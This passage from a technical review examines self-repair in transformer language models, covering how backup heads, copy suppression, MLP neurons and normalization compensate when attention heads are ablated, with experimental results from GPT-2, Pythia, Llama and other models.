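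Most heads contribute strongly to the right token only occasionally, so an average over all text mixes a few relevant cases with a lot of noise. To compare models, Rushing and Nanda therefore kept only the 2% of tokens on which each head had its largest direct effect. They found self-repair in many later layers of GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models, though the amount differed widely between heads, even within a layer. These results do not show what happens on the other 98% of tokens.

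The repair also varied erratically from token to token. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 tokens for each of four heads in Pythia-410M. Two of the heads looked clearly repaired on average, but the results for individual tokens were widely scattered. A third head often had a large direct effect, but this effect bore no clear relation to how much removing the head hurt the model's predictions. Contrary to Rushing and Nanda's expectation, single heads did not behave more regularly than whole layers.

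Several outcomes are possible for a head with a direct effect of 0.5, and one more case shows what happens when the head opposes the right token. We assume the replacement output has no direct effect of its own.

| Direct effect | Change in logit after removal | Self-repair | Interpretation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | no net repair |
| 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 | partial repair |
| 0.5 | +0.1 | 0.6 | overcorrection: the model does better without the head |
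| 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.3 | breakage: later components also do worse |
| −0.5 | +0.2 | −0.3 | partial repair of a head that opposed the right token |

The last two rows have the same self-repair value but opposite meanings, so the value is hard to interpret without the head's direct effect. Averages are also hard to interpret, because breakage on some tokens can cancel repair on others.

Percentages are a worse measure because they can become very large when the direct effect is small. If a head adds 0.01 to a logit and the logit rises by 0.1 when the head is removed, self-repair is 0.11, or 1,100% of the direct effect. A few such tokens can dominate an average. Rushing and Nanda had to use only tokens with large direct effects, and cut off values below 0% or above 100%, to estimate the share of self-repair due to normalization. They describe the result as directional rather than precise.

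Rushing and Nanda still think that ablation can find the main components behind a behavior. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so a head may stand out even if self-repair hides much of its effect. Ablation is more likely to misclassify borderline heads, particularly if the model compensates for some of them more than others.

### Larger and newer models

The most detailed recent measurements come from Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*. They tested six Pythia models on the IOI task, in which the model must name the person who receives the drink. Their targets were retrieval heads, which attend to a name earlier in the sentence and raise its logit. They set the outputs of the strongest ones to zero until they had removed about 0.8 logits of direct contribution to the right name's lead over the wrong one. Subtracting the change in direct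 contribution from the change in the lead gives the self-repair:

| Model | Direct contribution removed | Change in the right name's lead | Self-repair | Share repaired |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-410M | 0.797 | +0.067 | 0.864 | 108% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.795 | +0.226 | 1.021 | 128% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.756 | +0.027 | 0.783 | 104% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.888 | −0.476 | 0.412 | 46% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.829 | −0.561 | 0.268 | 32% |
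| Pythia-12B | 0.851 | −0.581 | 0.270 | 32% |

The three smaller models did slightly better without the heads, while the three larger ones recovered less than half of the loss. A small effect in a small model is therefore poor evidence about the same kind of head in a large one. Gupta and colleagues report a similar trend in the OPT model family. These results all come from templated sentences and from removing several heads together, so the percentages cannot be compared with Rushing and Nanda's results for single heads.

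Compensation also occurs when heads are damaged but still active. Gupta and colleagues reduced the numerical precision of the weights in ten of Pythia-410M's retrieval heads, using deliberately crude settings. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the correct name's lead fell by only 0.54.

Training can also change the amount of self-repair. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) applied Rushing and Nanda's formula to head 9 in layer 9, one of GPT-2 Small's name movers. It reports that self-repair of this head grew steadily as the model trained further on the IOI task, then shifted abruptly. *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (2026) measured how every later layer in toy models responded when each earlier one was removed, and found that the Hydra effect emerges along with induction heads.

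A model might compensate in this way for any disturbance of similar size, whatever information it removes. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) tested this in a vision model by comparing each ablation with an artificial change of the same size at the same position. The compensation depended on what the removed block had computed, not just on the size of the disturbance. Gong and colleagues ran a comparable check on GPT-2 Small. They removed other sets of three heads whose removal did about as much damage as removing the three main name movers. The known backup heads did not stand out after these removals.

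### Compensation that the sum misses

Both formulas measure the final logit of one token, or the difference between the final logits of two. After an ablation, a later head may also replace information that other components need. McGrath and colleagues raise the possibility that attention layer 20 was restoring missing features as well as raising the answer's logit, but their measurements cannot determine whether it was.

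Ahmad and colleagues argue that earlier studies found compensating components only in late layers because they measured direct effects, which are a less reliable guide to a component's role the further it is from the output. They instead measure each component's total effect twice, once in the normal model and once after disturbing an earlier component. Each time, they replace the activity of the component being measured with its value on a matching prompt that has the opposite answer, and see how far the model's preference for the right answer falls. With this method they found compensating components in Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B when the models judged whether statements were true or false.

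A simpler alternative is to stop a suspected backup from responding. Gong and colleagues remove a set of heads $S$ and measure the model's margin $m$, the right answer's lead over its rival. They then repeat the ablation with another component $u$ frozen at its output from the normal run:

$$\text{repair}(u \mid S) = m(\text{remove } S) - m(\text{remove } S,\ \text{freeze } u)$$

If the margin falls further when $u$ cannot respond, then $u$ was repairing some of the damage. In GPT-2 Small, removing the three main name movers lowered the IOI margin only from 2.57 to 2.29. The combined direct effect of eight known backup heads rose by 1.11, from 0.57 to 1.68. But freezing those eight heads lowered the margin by only another 0.57, presumably because other components compensated once the backups could not.

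The net change in direct effects can also understate how much the rest of the model compensates. In Pythia-12B, the direct effects of the remaining attention heads rose by a net 0.07 logits after Gupta and colleagues' ablation, not counting heads that normally suppress the answer. Yet freezing the heads that had responded most helpfully lowered the model's performance by about 0.30 logits. The net figure includes heads whose changes did harm, and it omits anything that the helpful heads passed on to later components.

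### Induction heads with little direct effect

McGrath and colleagues found that ablating early layers of Chinchilla had large total effects even though those layers had almost no direct effect. For such components the self-repair formula hardly works at all. A previous-token head, for example, has no direct effect on the logit of "plum", so the formula reduces to

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - 0 = \Delta\text{logit}$$

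Suppose removing the head lowers the logit by 2, but would have lowered it by 5 if a second previous-token head in a later layer had not partly taken over. The formula gives −2, the same value it would give for a drop of 2 with no compensation, so it misses the 3 logits of compensation. Freezing the second head at its normal output would reveal them, because the logit would then fall by 5.

Some induction heads have the same problem. A head that copies "plum" at the position where the model predicts the next token has a direct effect that the formula can use. In the IOI circuit, however, induction heads act where the subject's name appears for the second time, and later heads carry the result to the end of the sentence, so the induction heads have no direct effect on the answer. Researchers should check whether a head has a direct effect before interpreting its self-repair score.

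There is little evidence on how much models compensate for missing induction heads. Rushing and Nanda remark that previous-token and induction heads do not seem to be self-repaired, but they call this anecdotal, and their method suits only heads that write directly to the output. Gong and colleagues included induction heads in their freezing tests, measuring how well models continue repeated tokens, but they used the results to check a method for finding backups, not to estimate how much of the loss the model recovers.

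*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) measured only the total effect. It replaced the outputs of each model's five strongest induction heads with averages and tested how much better the model still predicted a block of random tokens the second time it appeared. The ablation removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of this improvement, depending on the model. The losses were smallest in GPT-2 Large (3.6%) and GPT-2 Medium (4.7%), which the study describes as extreme cases of compensation. But other heads among GPT-2 Large's 720 may already have been copying the sequence before the ablation, which would be redundancy rather than self-repair.

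## Which components compensate, and how

A self-repair score measures how much a model compensates for an ablation, but not which components are responsible. To identify them, researchers compare individual heads, layers or neurons before and after the ablation, then test why the largest contributors changed. They have found four mechanisms. Backup heads start doing the removed heads' job. Copy-suppression heads suppress a predicted token less than they normally do, and so do some MLP neurons. The final normalization step scales up the remaining signals. Much of the evidence comes from the IOI task, and little from induction heads.

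### Backup heads

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found backup heads while working out how GPT-2 Small solves the IOI task. They traced the behavior to 26 attention heads. Three of these, the name movers 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (numbered by layer, then head), perform the last step. At the end of "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", they attend mostly to "Mary" and raise its logit.

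To check that they had not missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues removed all three at once, replacing their outputs with averages over sentences with unrelated names. To their surprise, the model could still do the task. The right name's average lead over the wrong one, 3.56 logits in the intact model, fell by only 5%. When they measured every head's direct effect again in the damaged model, heads that had contributed little before were now the main contributors. They picked eight that had an effect above 2%, a cut-off they described as arbitrary, and did not already belong to another part of the circuit. They named these heads backup name movers.

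Before the removal, the eight heads behaved in quite different ways:

| Heads | Where they attend in the intact model | What they write |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9.0, 10.1, 10.6, 10.10 | Mostly "Mary", like the name movers | Raise "Mary" |
| 10.2, 11.9 | "Mary" and the first "John" equally | Raise both names |
| 11.2 | More to the first "John" | Raises mainly "John" |
| 9.7 | The second "John" | Unclear |

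(For head 9.7, the main text of the study describes copying of the second "John", while its appendix describes negative writing.)

Layer order makes the label "backup" doubtful for two of these heads. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 are in the same layer as two of the name movers and come before the third, so removing the name movers cannot change what they write at the end of the sentence. Their measured effect can still grow, because Wang and colleagues' measure lets the MLP layers between a head and the output respond. The other six heads can change what they write, at least in response to losing the two name movers in layer 9.

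Rushing and Nanda saw some of the backup heads moving names on more general text with nothing ablated. When they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers read, the backups began to move names too. This is equivalent to removing everything between the two sets of heads, so something in between normally keeps the backups from acting on the IOI task. This suppression also explains why single ablations don't reveal the eight backup heads, which Gong and colleagues found rank low until the name movers are gone.

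Wang and colleagues guessed that the model had learned to compensate because of dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it does not rely on any one of them. But McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect in a Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation.

### Copy suppression

Two heads in the IOI circuit, 10.7 and 11.10, normally lower the logit of the correct name, "Mary". Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers. After the knockout, 11.10 lowered that logit less, and 10.7 raised it.

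*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) explains this by studying what head 10.7 does on ordinary text. In the phrase "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again because it has already appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression. It happens only when earlier components already predict a token that has appeared in the text.

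They tested the copy-suppression account in three ways. First, they sampled from the 5% of predictions that the head affected most, and 80% of the samples fitted the pattern. Second, they examined the head's parameters and found that, for 84.7% of the vocabulary, attending to a token puts it among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowers most. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, predicting a token makes the head attend to that token more than to any other. Third, they removed everything the head does except copy suppression, and the reduced head kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's output.

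In the IOI task, the name movers supply the prediction that these heads suppress. When a researcher removes the name movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, the suppressing heads attend to it less, and they subtract less from its logit. To check this, McDougall and colleagues replaced only the signal that the suppressing heads receive from the name movers with the signal from a sentence about other people. The heads had attended more to "Mary" than to "John", but now attended to the two names about equally, with a remaining difference of 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10.

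To see how much of the repair this explains, let $x_c$ be a later component's contribution to the right name's lead before the name movers are gone, and $y_c$ its contribution afterwards. Its share of the repair is

$$\text{share}_c = \frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}$$

The two suppressing heads had a combined share of 39%. A change from −2 to −1 counts as much here as a change from 0 to 1, although a head at −1 still opposes the right name and a head at 1 supports it.

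Gupta and colleagues tested the contribution of copy suppression more directly by holding it fixed. Removing Pythia-410M's strongest retrieval heads had slightly raised the correct name's lead. When they repeated the removal with the main backup heads frozen at their normal output, the lead fell by 0.078 logits. With two copy-suppression heads frozen as well, it fell by 0.728, nearly all of the 0.797 that the removed heads had contributed. In Pythia-12B, also freezing the copy-suppression heads made a much smaller difference, increasing the drop from 0.878 to 1.018.

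Suppressing heads can also compensate for each other. If head 10.7 is missing, the copied token stays strongly predicted, so head 11.10 suppresses it more. In that case self-repair lowers the token's logit.

### Opposite changes in attention

Backup heads and copy-suppression heads both help the right name after the name movers are gone, but their attention moves in opposite directions. McDougall and colleagues describe the contrast as follows, here with "Mary" as the right name:

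| | Copy-suppression head | Backup head |
| --- | --- | --- |
| While name movers predict "Mary" | Attends to "Mary" more | Attends to "Mary" less |
| Effect of attending to "Mary" | Lowers its logit | Raises its logit |
| After the name movers are gone | Attends less, subtracts less | Attends more, adds more |

The evidence for the first row comes from the model's parameters. For 141 names, McDougall and colleagues combined the parameters that determine what a name mover writes with those that determine where a later head attends. This showed that when a name mover copies a name, the suppressing heads attend more to that name and the backups attend less.

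The backup heads are harder to explain than the suppressing ones. McDougall and colleagues split the change in the name movers' output into the part that directly raises the logit of "Mary" and the rest, and passed only one part at a time to later heads. Leaving out the "Mary" part hardly changed how most of the backup heads responded, so these heads must depend on other information in the name movers' output, rather than only on whether the residual stream already favors "Mary". They could not identify that information. The rest of the change also affects the suppressing heads to some extent, so copy suppression does not fully explain even those heads.

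The signal may also take an indirect route. In Pythia-410M, Gupta and colleagues blocked the retrieval heads' output from reaching selected backup heads but let it reach every other component. The backups' contribution stayed about the same or fell slightly, whereas it rose when they removed the retrieval heads altogether. So the backups in that model apparently respond to changes in components between them and the retrieval heads. This doesn't fit easily with the direct link that McDougall and colleagues inferred from GPT-2 Small's parameters, though the two models may work differently.

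### MLP neurons that erase less

After ablations in Chinchilla's later layers, much of the compensation came from MLP layers subtracting less from the answer's logit. Rushing and Nanda call such a subtraction "erasure" only if the MLP layer subtracts *because of* what the earlier component wrote. If a third component causes both the earlier component's addition to the logit and the MLP layer's subtraction, ablating the earlier component leaves the subtraction in place and there is no repair.

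Rushing and Nanda looked for the individual neurons responsible for self-repair. They ablated Pythia-160M's head 10.11, which comes just before the final MLP layer, and kept the 2% of tokens on which that layer compensated most. For each token, they found the neuron whose direct effect improved the most. This neuron typically lowered the correct token's logit, and lowered it less after the ablation. They call this change anti-erasure.

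The MLP layer as a whole nearly always raised the right token's logit on the same tokens, even before the ablation. A researcher who measured only the whole layer would see it raise the logit more after the ablation, and might take it for a backup. The neuron measurements show that part of this increase came from neurons in the layer that still lowered the logit, but by less than before.

A few neurons can do much of the compensating. The final MLP layer of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons. When Rushing and Nanda ablated one late attention head, then on more than 40% of the tokens they examined, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect. They found similarly uneven contributions in GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M.

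These neurons account for only part of what the layer does. Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 40% of the neurons in the final layer change by small but noticeable amounts, which largely cancel out. The repair from the most helpful neurons alone can therefore add up to more than the layer's total. Among the most helpful neurons in Llama-7B, only the top one was an eraser on average.

The neurons also differ from one text to another. For head 10.11, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens with the most repair. It is therefore impractical to stop the repair across ordinary text by freezing a short, fixed list of erasing neurons.

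*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* found a related kind of cancellation between neighboring layers, and *Closed Gates Leak* (2026) traces part of it to the design of newer MLP layers, where each neuron multiplies its input by a second value, the gate. A closed gate should block the signal, but a common gate function returns a small negative number instead of zero. A neuron that strengthens a signal when its gate is open therefore weakens it slightly when the gate is closed. Many neurons in early and middle layers are of this kind, and their gates are rarely open, so together they shrink the signal they read. If an ablation removes the previous layer's output, the next MLP layer has less to shrink, even if no neuron specializes in opposing a particular answer.

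### Normalization

Even if no later head or neuron changes its output, the last normalization step can offset part of the effect of removing a head. This step divides the final residual stream vector by a scale $S$, which is proportional to the vector's length. The removal usually shortens the vector, so $S$ shrinks and every remaining contribution grows.

Rushing and Nanda derive the size of this effect for a head with nothing after it except normalization. Let $r$ be the final residual stream and $w$ the direction that favors the right token. Leaving out the constant term, the token's logit is

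$$\text{logit} = \frac{w \cdot r}{S}$$

The ablation changes the head's output by $\Delta h$, and this changes the scale to $S'$. The new logit is

$$\text{logit}' = \frac{w \cdot (r + \Delta h)}{S'} = \frac{S}{S'}\left(\frac{w \cdot r}{S} + \frac{w \cdot \Delta h}{S}\right)$$

The first term in the brackets is the old logit. The second is $\Delta DE$, the change in the head's direct effect, measured with the old scale. Subtracting the old logit from both sides gives

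$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE$$

If the scale stays the same, $S/S'$ is 1 and the logit changes by exactly $\Delta DE$. Now suppose that the right token has a logit of 15, the head contributed 0.5 to it, and removing the head makes $S/S'$ equal to 1.02. Then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = 0.02 \times 15 + 1.02 \times (-0.5) = 0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$$

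The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, which gives a self-repair score of 0.29. A 2% change in the scale offsets more than half of the loss because it applies to the whole logit, not only to the head's small part of it. At a ratio of about 1.034, the ablation would not change the logit.

But normalization also scales up the logits of rival tokens. Suppose the closest rival had a logit of 12, which the head did not affect. The rival rises to 12.24 while the right token falls to 14.79, so the right token's lead shrinks from 3 to 2.55. With the scale held fixed, the lead would have shrunk by 0.5 instead of 0.45. Normalization has restored 0.29 of the right token's logit but only 0.05 of its lead. Studies that measure one logit will therefore tend to find more repair from normalization than studies that measure the difference between two likely answers.

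Rushing and Nanda confirmed that the scale usually shrinks. They ablated head 11.2 in Pythia-160M by replacing its output with its output on other text, and looked at the 2% of tokens where the head had its largest direct effect. $S/S'$ was above 1 on about 91% of them. They argue that a head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the residual stream, especially when several components predict the same token. Removing that output then shortens the residual stream vector, and the unrelated replacement is unlikely to restore its length.

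Rushing and Nanda used Pythia to separate normalization from the other mechanisms. In Pythia, each layer's attention heads and MLP run in parallel, so only normalization comes after a head in the last layer. The researchers still found self-repair when they ablated such heads.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* roughly estimates that normalization might account for about 30% of self-repair across many models and layers. The calculation divides the repair from normalization by the head's direct effect, not by the total repair. For example, if a head's direct effect is 0.5 and normalization restores 0.15, the result is 30%. If the total repair in that case is 0.3, normalization supplied half of it.

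Ahmad and colleagues found a much smaller role for normalization. When four models judged whether statements were true or false, it explained at most 4.5% of the compensation that they checked. Differences in method could explain the gap. They measured how much individual components supported one answer over the other, and they disturbed the model by replacing a neuron's activation with its value on the opposite statement, which need not reduce the residual stream's norm.

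### How the mechanisms add up

Gupta and colleagues divided the model's repair after losing retrieval heads into three parts: weaker copy suppression, changes in all other heads and MLP layers, and normalization. When they removed the ten strongest retrieval heads from GPT-2 XL, the model recovered 0.97 logits of the correct name's lead. Weaker copy suppression contributed 0.32, the other heads and MLP layers 0.51, and normalization about 0.14. When they removed more than about 140 heads, normalization slightly increased the damage.

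They call the second part the backup response, but it would also include the effect of MLP neurons erasing less, so not all of the 0.51 logits are evidence of heads taking over a function.

The balance changes with model size. Small Pythia models suppress the right name strongly in normal operation, so they have a lot of suppression to release:

| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copy suppression in the intact model | 1.1 logits | 0.2 logits |
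| Share of the right name's lead | 25% | 5% |
| Share of a 0.5-logit loss left after suppression weakens | 27% | Nearly 90% |
| Share of the remaining loss restored by other attention heads | About 80% | About 9% |

The last row comes from a separate test with a larger loss (about 0.8 logits), so the rows do not combine exactly, but they show that both kinds of compensation are weaker in the large model.

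Gupta and colleagues suggest a reason for the difference in suppression. In the four smaller models, the right name's lead peaks partway through the layers and then falls, as if later heads were correcting an overshoot. In the two largest models, the lead is highest at the output, so there is less to correct. During training, suppression and overshoot broadly rose and fell together, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

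One possible explanation for the weaker response of other heads is that their changes cancel out. A single head supplied 90% of the positive attention response in Pythia-1B, compared with 34 heads in Pythia-12B. With so many heads responding, some may offset others. Gupta and colleagues have not tested this explanation.

### Which mechanisms apply to induction heads

The experiments on backup heads and copy suppression removed name movers or retrieval heads. Rushing and Nanda chose the heads for their neuron experiments by layer and direct effect, without selecting for induction. None of these results shows that the same components compensate for a missing induction head. Singh and colleagues showed redundancy rather than self-repair when they found that weaker induction heads can cover for the strongest one.

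Copy suppression has the closest connection to induction. On repeated random tokens, some heads attend as induction heads do but *lower* the logit of the token that came next. McDougall and colleagues found that heads which do this strongly also tend to suppress the right name in the IOI task, and in GPT-2 Small, head 10.7 ranked first on both measures. Such heads probably oppose induction heads in the intact model. If they respond to the induction heads' prediction, removing those induction heads should reduce the suppression, but the correlation alone does not establish this.

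For normalization, the equation applies to any head that writes directly to the output, including an induction head at the position where it copies a token. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes "entropy neurons" in the last MLP layer, which make a model less confident, largely through normalization. About a dozen of the 768 directions in GPT-2 Small's residual stream have almost no direct effect on the logits, and these neurons write almost entirely in those directions. Their output lengthens the residual stream vector, so normalization shrinks all the logits together. With the normalization scale held fixed, ablating these neurons had much less effect. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) supports this account. It found that removing the three strongest such neurons from GPT-2 Medium changed the spread of the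 model's probabilities far more than its loss.

On repeated text, entropy neurons reduce the model's confidence in the continuation. Stolfo and colleagues found that ablating induction heads in GPT-2 Small made most of these neurons substantially less active. The neurons should then increase the residual stream's norm less, so normalization should shrink the logits less. This would offset part of the lost confidence in the copied token if that token still had the highest logit. But it could not restore a copied token that had lost the top rank, because scaling all the logits together does not change their order.

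Joint removals provide evidence against backup in some models. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* separately removed the five strongest induction heads, the rest of a larger group of heads associated with induction, and the whole group. If the two parts backed each other up, removing both should do more damage than the separate removals added together. In the four models where removing the five heads alone mattered, removing the whole group did much less damage than that sum. We would expect this if the two parts work in sequence, as previous-token heads and induction heads do, because breaking either part then stops the same behavior. The comparison is uninformative for models in which removing the five heads alone made little difference.

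## Whether ablation recruits spare parts or releases existing opposition

A later component may contribute more after an ablation for either of two reasons. In recruitment, the component is a spare part that did little while the ablated head was working and switched on when that head failed. In release, the component was already opposing the head's signal, and the ablation only removed what it was opposing. Backup heads are the standard example of recruitment, and copy suppression is the clearest example of release.

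A knockout understates what a head did in the intact model if a dormant backup made up part of the loss, but it correctly measures the head's net contribution if a later component had already been canceling part of the head's signal.

Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation. Ahmad and colleagues argue that it has a single explanation, the release of existing opposition.

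### The dose axis

An ordinary ablation compares the model with and without a component. A backup that switches on at a threshold can give the same results in that comparison as an opposing component whose effect weakens in proportion to the disturbance. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the disturbance in steps.

The experiment used four models that judged whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false counterpart that differed only in the fact it asserted. In every model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for more than half of the model's preference for the correct verdict. These neurons are the "core" that the experiment disturbs.

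Let $a$ be a core neuron's activation on one statement and $a'$ its activation on the partner. The experiment sets the neuron to

$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}, \qquad \Delta = a' - a$$

The number $\lambda$ is the dose. Suppose the neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. When the model reads the true statement, a dose of +1 leaves the activation at 6. A dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint, 4, which favors neither verdict, and a dose of −1 sets it to 2, as if the statement were false. Any other replacement value also corresponds to some dose, including the values from zero, mean and resample ablation.

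At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured the total effect of a later component $r$ by giving it its value on the partner statement at the same dose. The resulting fall in the right verdict's lead is $r$'s contribution, $E_r$. It is negative if $r$ was opposing the right verdict. They propose that it follows a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $\text{own}_r$ is what $r$ contributes when the core favors neither verdict, and $\gamma_r$ is how strongly $r$ responds to the core. They call $r$ a relay if $\gamma_r$ is positive, meaning that $r$ passes the core's signal on, and a counterweight if $\gamma_r$ is negative, meaning that $r$ works against that signal.

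One counterweight in Gemma 2 9B is a neuron that promotes the word "wrong". On true statements, its fitted values are −0.33 for $\text{own}$ and −0.73 for $\gamma$. The fitted line therefore gives a contribution of −1.06 in the intact model, −0.33 at a dose of 0, and +0.40 at a dose of −1. The line is only approximate, since the measured values were −1.42 in the intact model and +0.47 at a dose of −1. At a dose of −1, the core supports the wrong verdict, and the neuron still opposes the core, so it supports the right one.

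### What the doses showed

Ahmad and colleagues chose the later components from the models' weights, before running any doses. They looked for neurons, and similar output directions of heads and MLP layers, that promote or suppress words such as "true", "wrong" and "fake". The core could affect 81 of these directions. Of those, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and the study counts these 68 (52 counterweights and 16 relays) as following the law.

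A nonzero slope does not show that the response is a straight line. To test for linearity, they fitted lines to the results at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then ran new doses of +½ and −½. The lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variation at the new doses, depending on the model. But the new doses lie between the fitted ones, so any smooth curve should do fairly well. A parabola through the original three doses had about a sixth of the line's squared error. Joining neighboring measurements with straight segments, which assumes no law, had about a quarter of the line's error. The evidence therefore supports a smooth, slightly curved response and does not favor a straight line over other smooth curves.

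The results cover one kind of task, measured at one token. The components had to have a readable connection with truth or falsity, so the ratio of 52 to 16 doesn't show how common counterweights are in general. The law holds only for doses between −1 and +1, where the core stays between its natural values for the two statements. Beyond −1, the responses level off.

The counterweights also differ greatly in size between models. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the largest subtracted about 5.7 logits from a total preference of 18.8, summed over true and false statements. In Llama 3 8B, the largest subtracted 0.10 from a total of 7.8. Individual counterweights can therefore account for very different amounts of compensation in the two models, even if they follow the same law.

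A second test used the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small. The core was two of the name movers, 9.6 and 9.9, and the partner of each sentence had the two names exchanged. Ten heads in the circuit come late enough to respond. Seven of them followed the law, all with negative slopes:

| Head | Role in the circuit | Slope $\gamma$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10.7 | Copy suppression | −0.886 |
| 11.2 | Backup | −0.127 |
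| 10.2 | Backup | −0.084 |
| 11.6 | Backup | −0.058 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.055 |
| 11.9 | Backup | −0.018 |
| 10.10 | Backup | −0.018 |

(The roles are as Ahmad and colleagues list them. Head 11.6 is not among the eight backups that Wang and colleagues named.)

The other suppressing head, 11.10, had a curved response. It responded to the name movers largely through head 10.7, which also changed with the dose. When the experimenters treated 10.7 as part of the core and controlled it too, the response of 11.10 became nearly straight and its slope almost quadrupled. This is good evidence that a simple coupling can produce an irregular response when it passes through another component.

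As a control, they tested heads that come too early for the core to affect, and none passed. Without the results from the intact model, however, one of these early heads passes and two of the late heads fail.

Ahmad and colleagues could also partly predict the size of a slope from the model's weights. In each of the four models, slopes tended to be larger for components whose weights read the direction in which the core writes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. Weights don't change during an ablation, so the connection must exist beforehand. But this does not rule out recruitment, because a dormant backup that responds to a missing signal also has to read that signal, and its weights should therefore show the same alignment.

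### Can a smooth response tell the two readings apart?

Gong and colleagues describe backup heads as being recruited, but they also found that these heads respond gradually. They scaled down the outputs of GPT-2 Small's three name movers in steps and measured the size of the eight backup heads' outputs relative to the intact model.

| Share of name movers' output removed | Right name's lead | Size of backups' output | Size of random heads' output | Further loss from ablating a backup |
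| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 2.583 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.047 |
| 25% | 2.502 | 1.038 | 1.002 | 0.062 |
| 50% | 2.441 | 1.077 | 1.003 | 0.076 |
| 75% | 2.398 | 1.114 | 1.005 | 0.090 |
| 100% | 2.357 | 1.150 | 1.006 | 0.104 |

The backups' output grows in almost equal steps, with no sign of a threshold, and so does the damage from also ablating a backup. But as a group, these heads were already helping the right name in the intact model, with a combined direct effect of 0.57 logits, so their proportional response doesn't establish that ablation released existing opposition.

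A negative slope does not determine where the line starts, as four hypothetical components show. A dose of +1 is the intact model, and at a dose of 0 the earlier signal is gone.

| Later component | Contribution at +1 | At +½ | At 0 | $\text{own}$ | $\gamma$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opposes the answer at first | −0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | −1.5 |
| Dormant, responds gradually | 0 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
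| Already helping | 0.5 | 1.25 | 2 | 2 | −1.5 |
| Dormant, switches on at a threshold | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | no straight line | no straight line |

The top three components have the same slope, so Ahmad and colleagues would call all of them counterweights. But only one opposes the right answer in the intact model. Similarly, head 10.0 in their results has a negative slope, even though it is one of the name movers that normally raise the right name's logit.

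For a dormant component like this one, recruitment and release seem to be two names for the same mechanism. A defender of release could say that the component is not really idle, because it has a standing contribution of 1.5 that the earlier signal suppresses until that signal is ablated. This is a fair description, and it fits the finding by McDougall and colleagues that name movers make backup heads attend less to the name, but it also describes how a backup switches on. Components can still differ in whether they lower the right answer's logit in the intact model, and a researcher has to measure that directly.

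Averages can also hide thresholds. A backup might switch on abruptly on every prompt, but at a different level of damage each time. If those levels are evenly spread, its average output will still rise in a straight line as damage increases. Both studies average over many prompts, and the results for partial removal also average over eight heads. Measuring how the backup responds to increasing damage on single prompts would be more informative.

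The two experiments also remove different things. Moving along the dose axis changes only what differs between two prompts and keeps what they share. In the earlier example, the core neuron never drops below 2 within the natural range. Similarly, the name movers still copy *a* name after the names in an IOI sentence are exchanged, so a backup that responds to whether any name has been copied might not react. Scaling the name movers' output towards zero removes this shared signal too.

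This could explain a disagreement about head 10.6. Ahmad and colleagues found no reliable slope for it, while Gong and colleagues saw its direct effect triple, from 0.07 to 0.21, when they removed the name movers completely. McDougall and colleagues had also found that most backups respond to something in the name movers' output other than the part that favors "Mary". The explanation is tentative because one study measured total effects and the other direct effects.

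So a smooth response rules out a switch that flips at the same level of damage on every prompt, but it does not rule out recruitment.

### Layers that cancel each other in ordinary runs

The strongest support for the view that ablation releases existing opposition comes from unablated models. Patrawala and colleagues found cancellation between neighboring layers in five of seven model families. Models learn this cancellation during pretraining. In OLMo 7B, it was absent 5% of the way through training, had begun to appear by 21%, and then grew stronger.

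The cancellation is selective. Patrawala and colleagues estimated how a layer responds to small changes along the directions in which the previous layer writes most strongly. The response was close to −1 for many of these directions, meaning the layer removes what the previous one added, and around +0.5 for others, meaning it strengthens the signal. Where neighboring layers did not cancel each other, most responses were near zero.

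They suggest that one layer adds several possible features and the next, with more context, cancels the wrong ones. At the end of "1,808,202", for example, a layer might add "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might cancel all but "million". Cancellation is more frequent on numbers, dates and punctuation, and it increases with the amount of preceding text, which fits this idea, but they did not test it directly.

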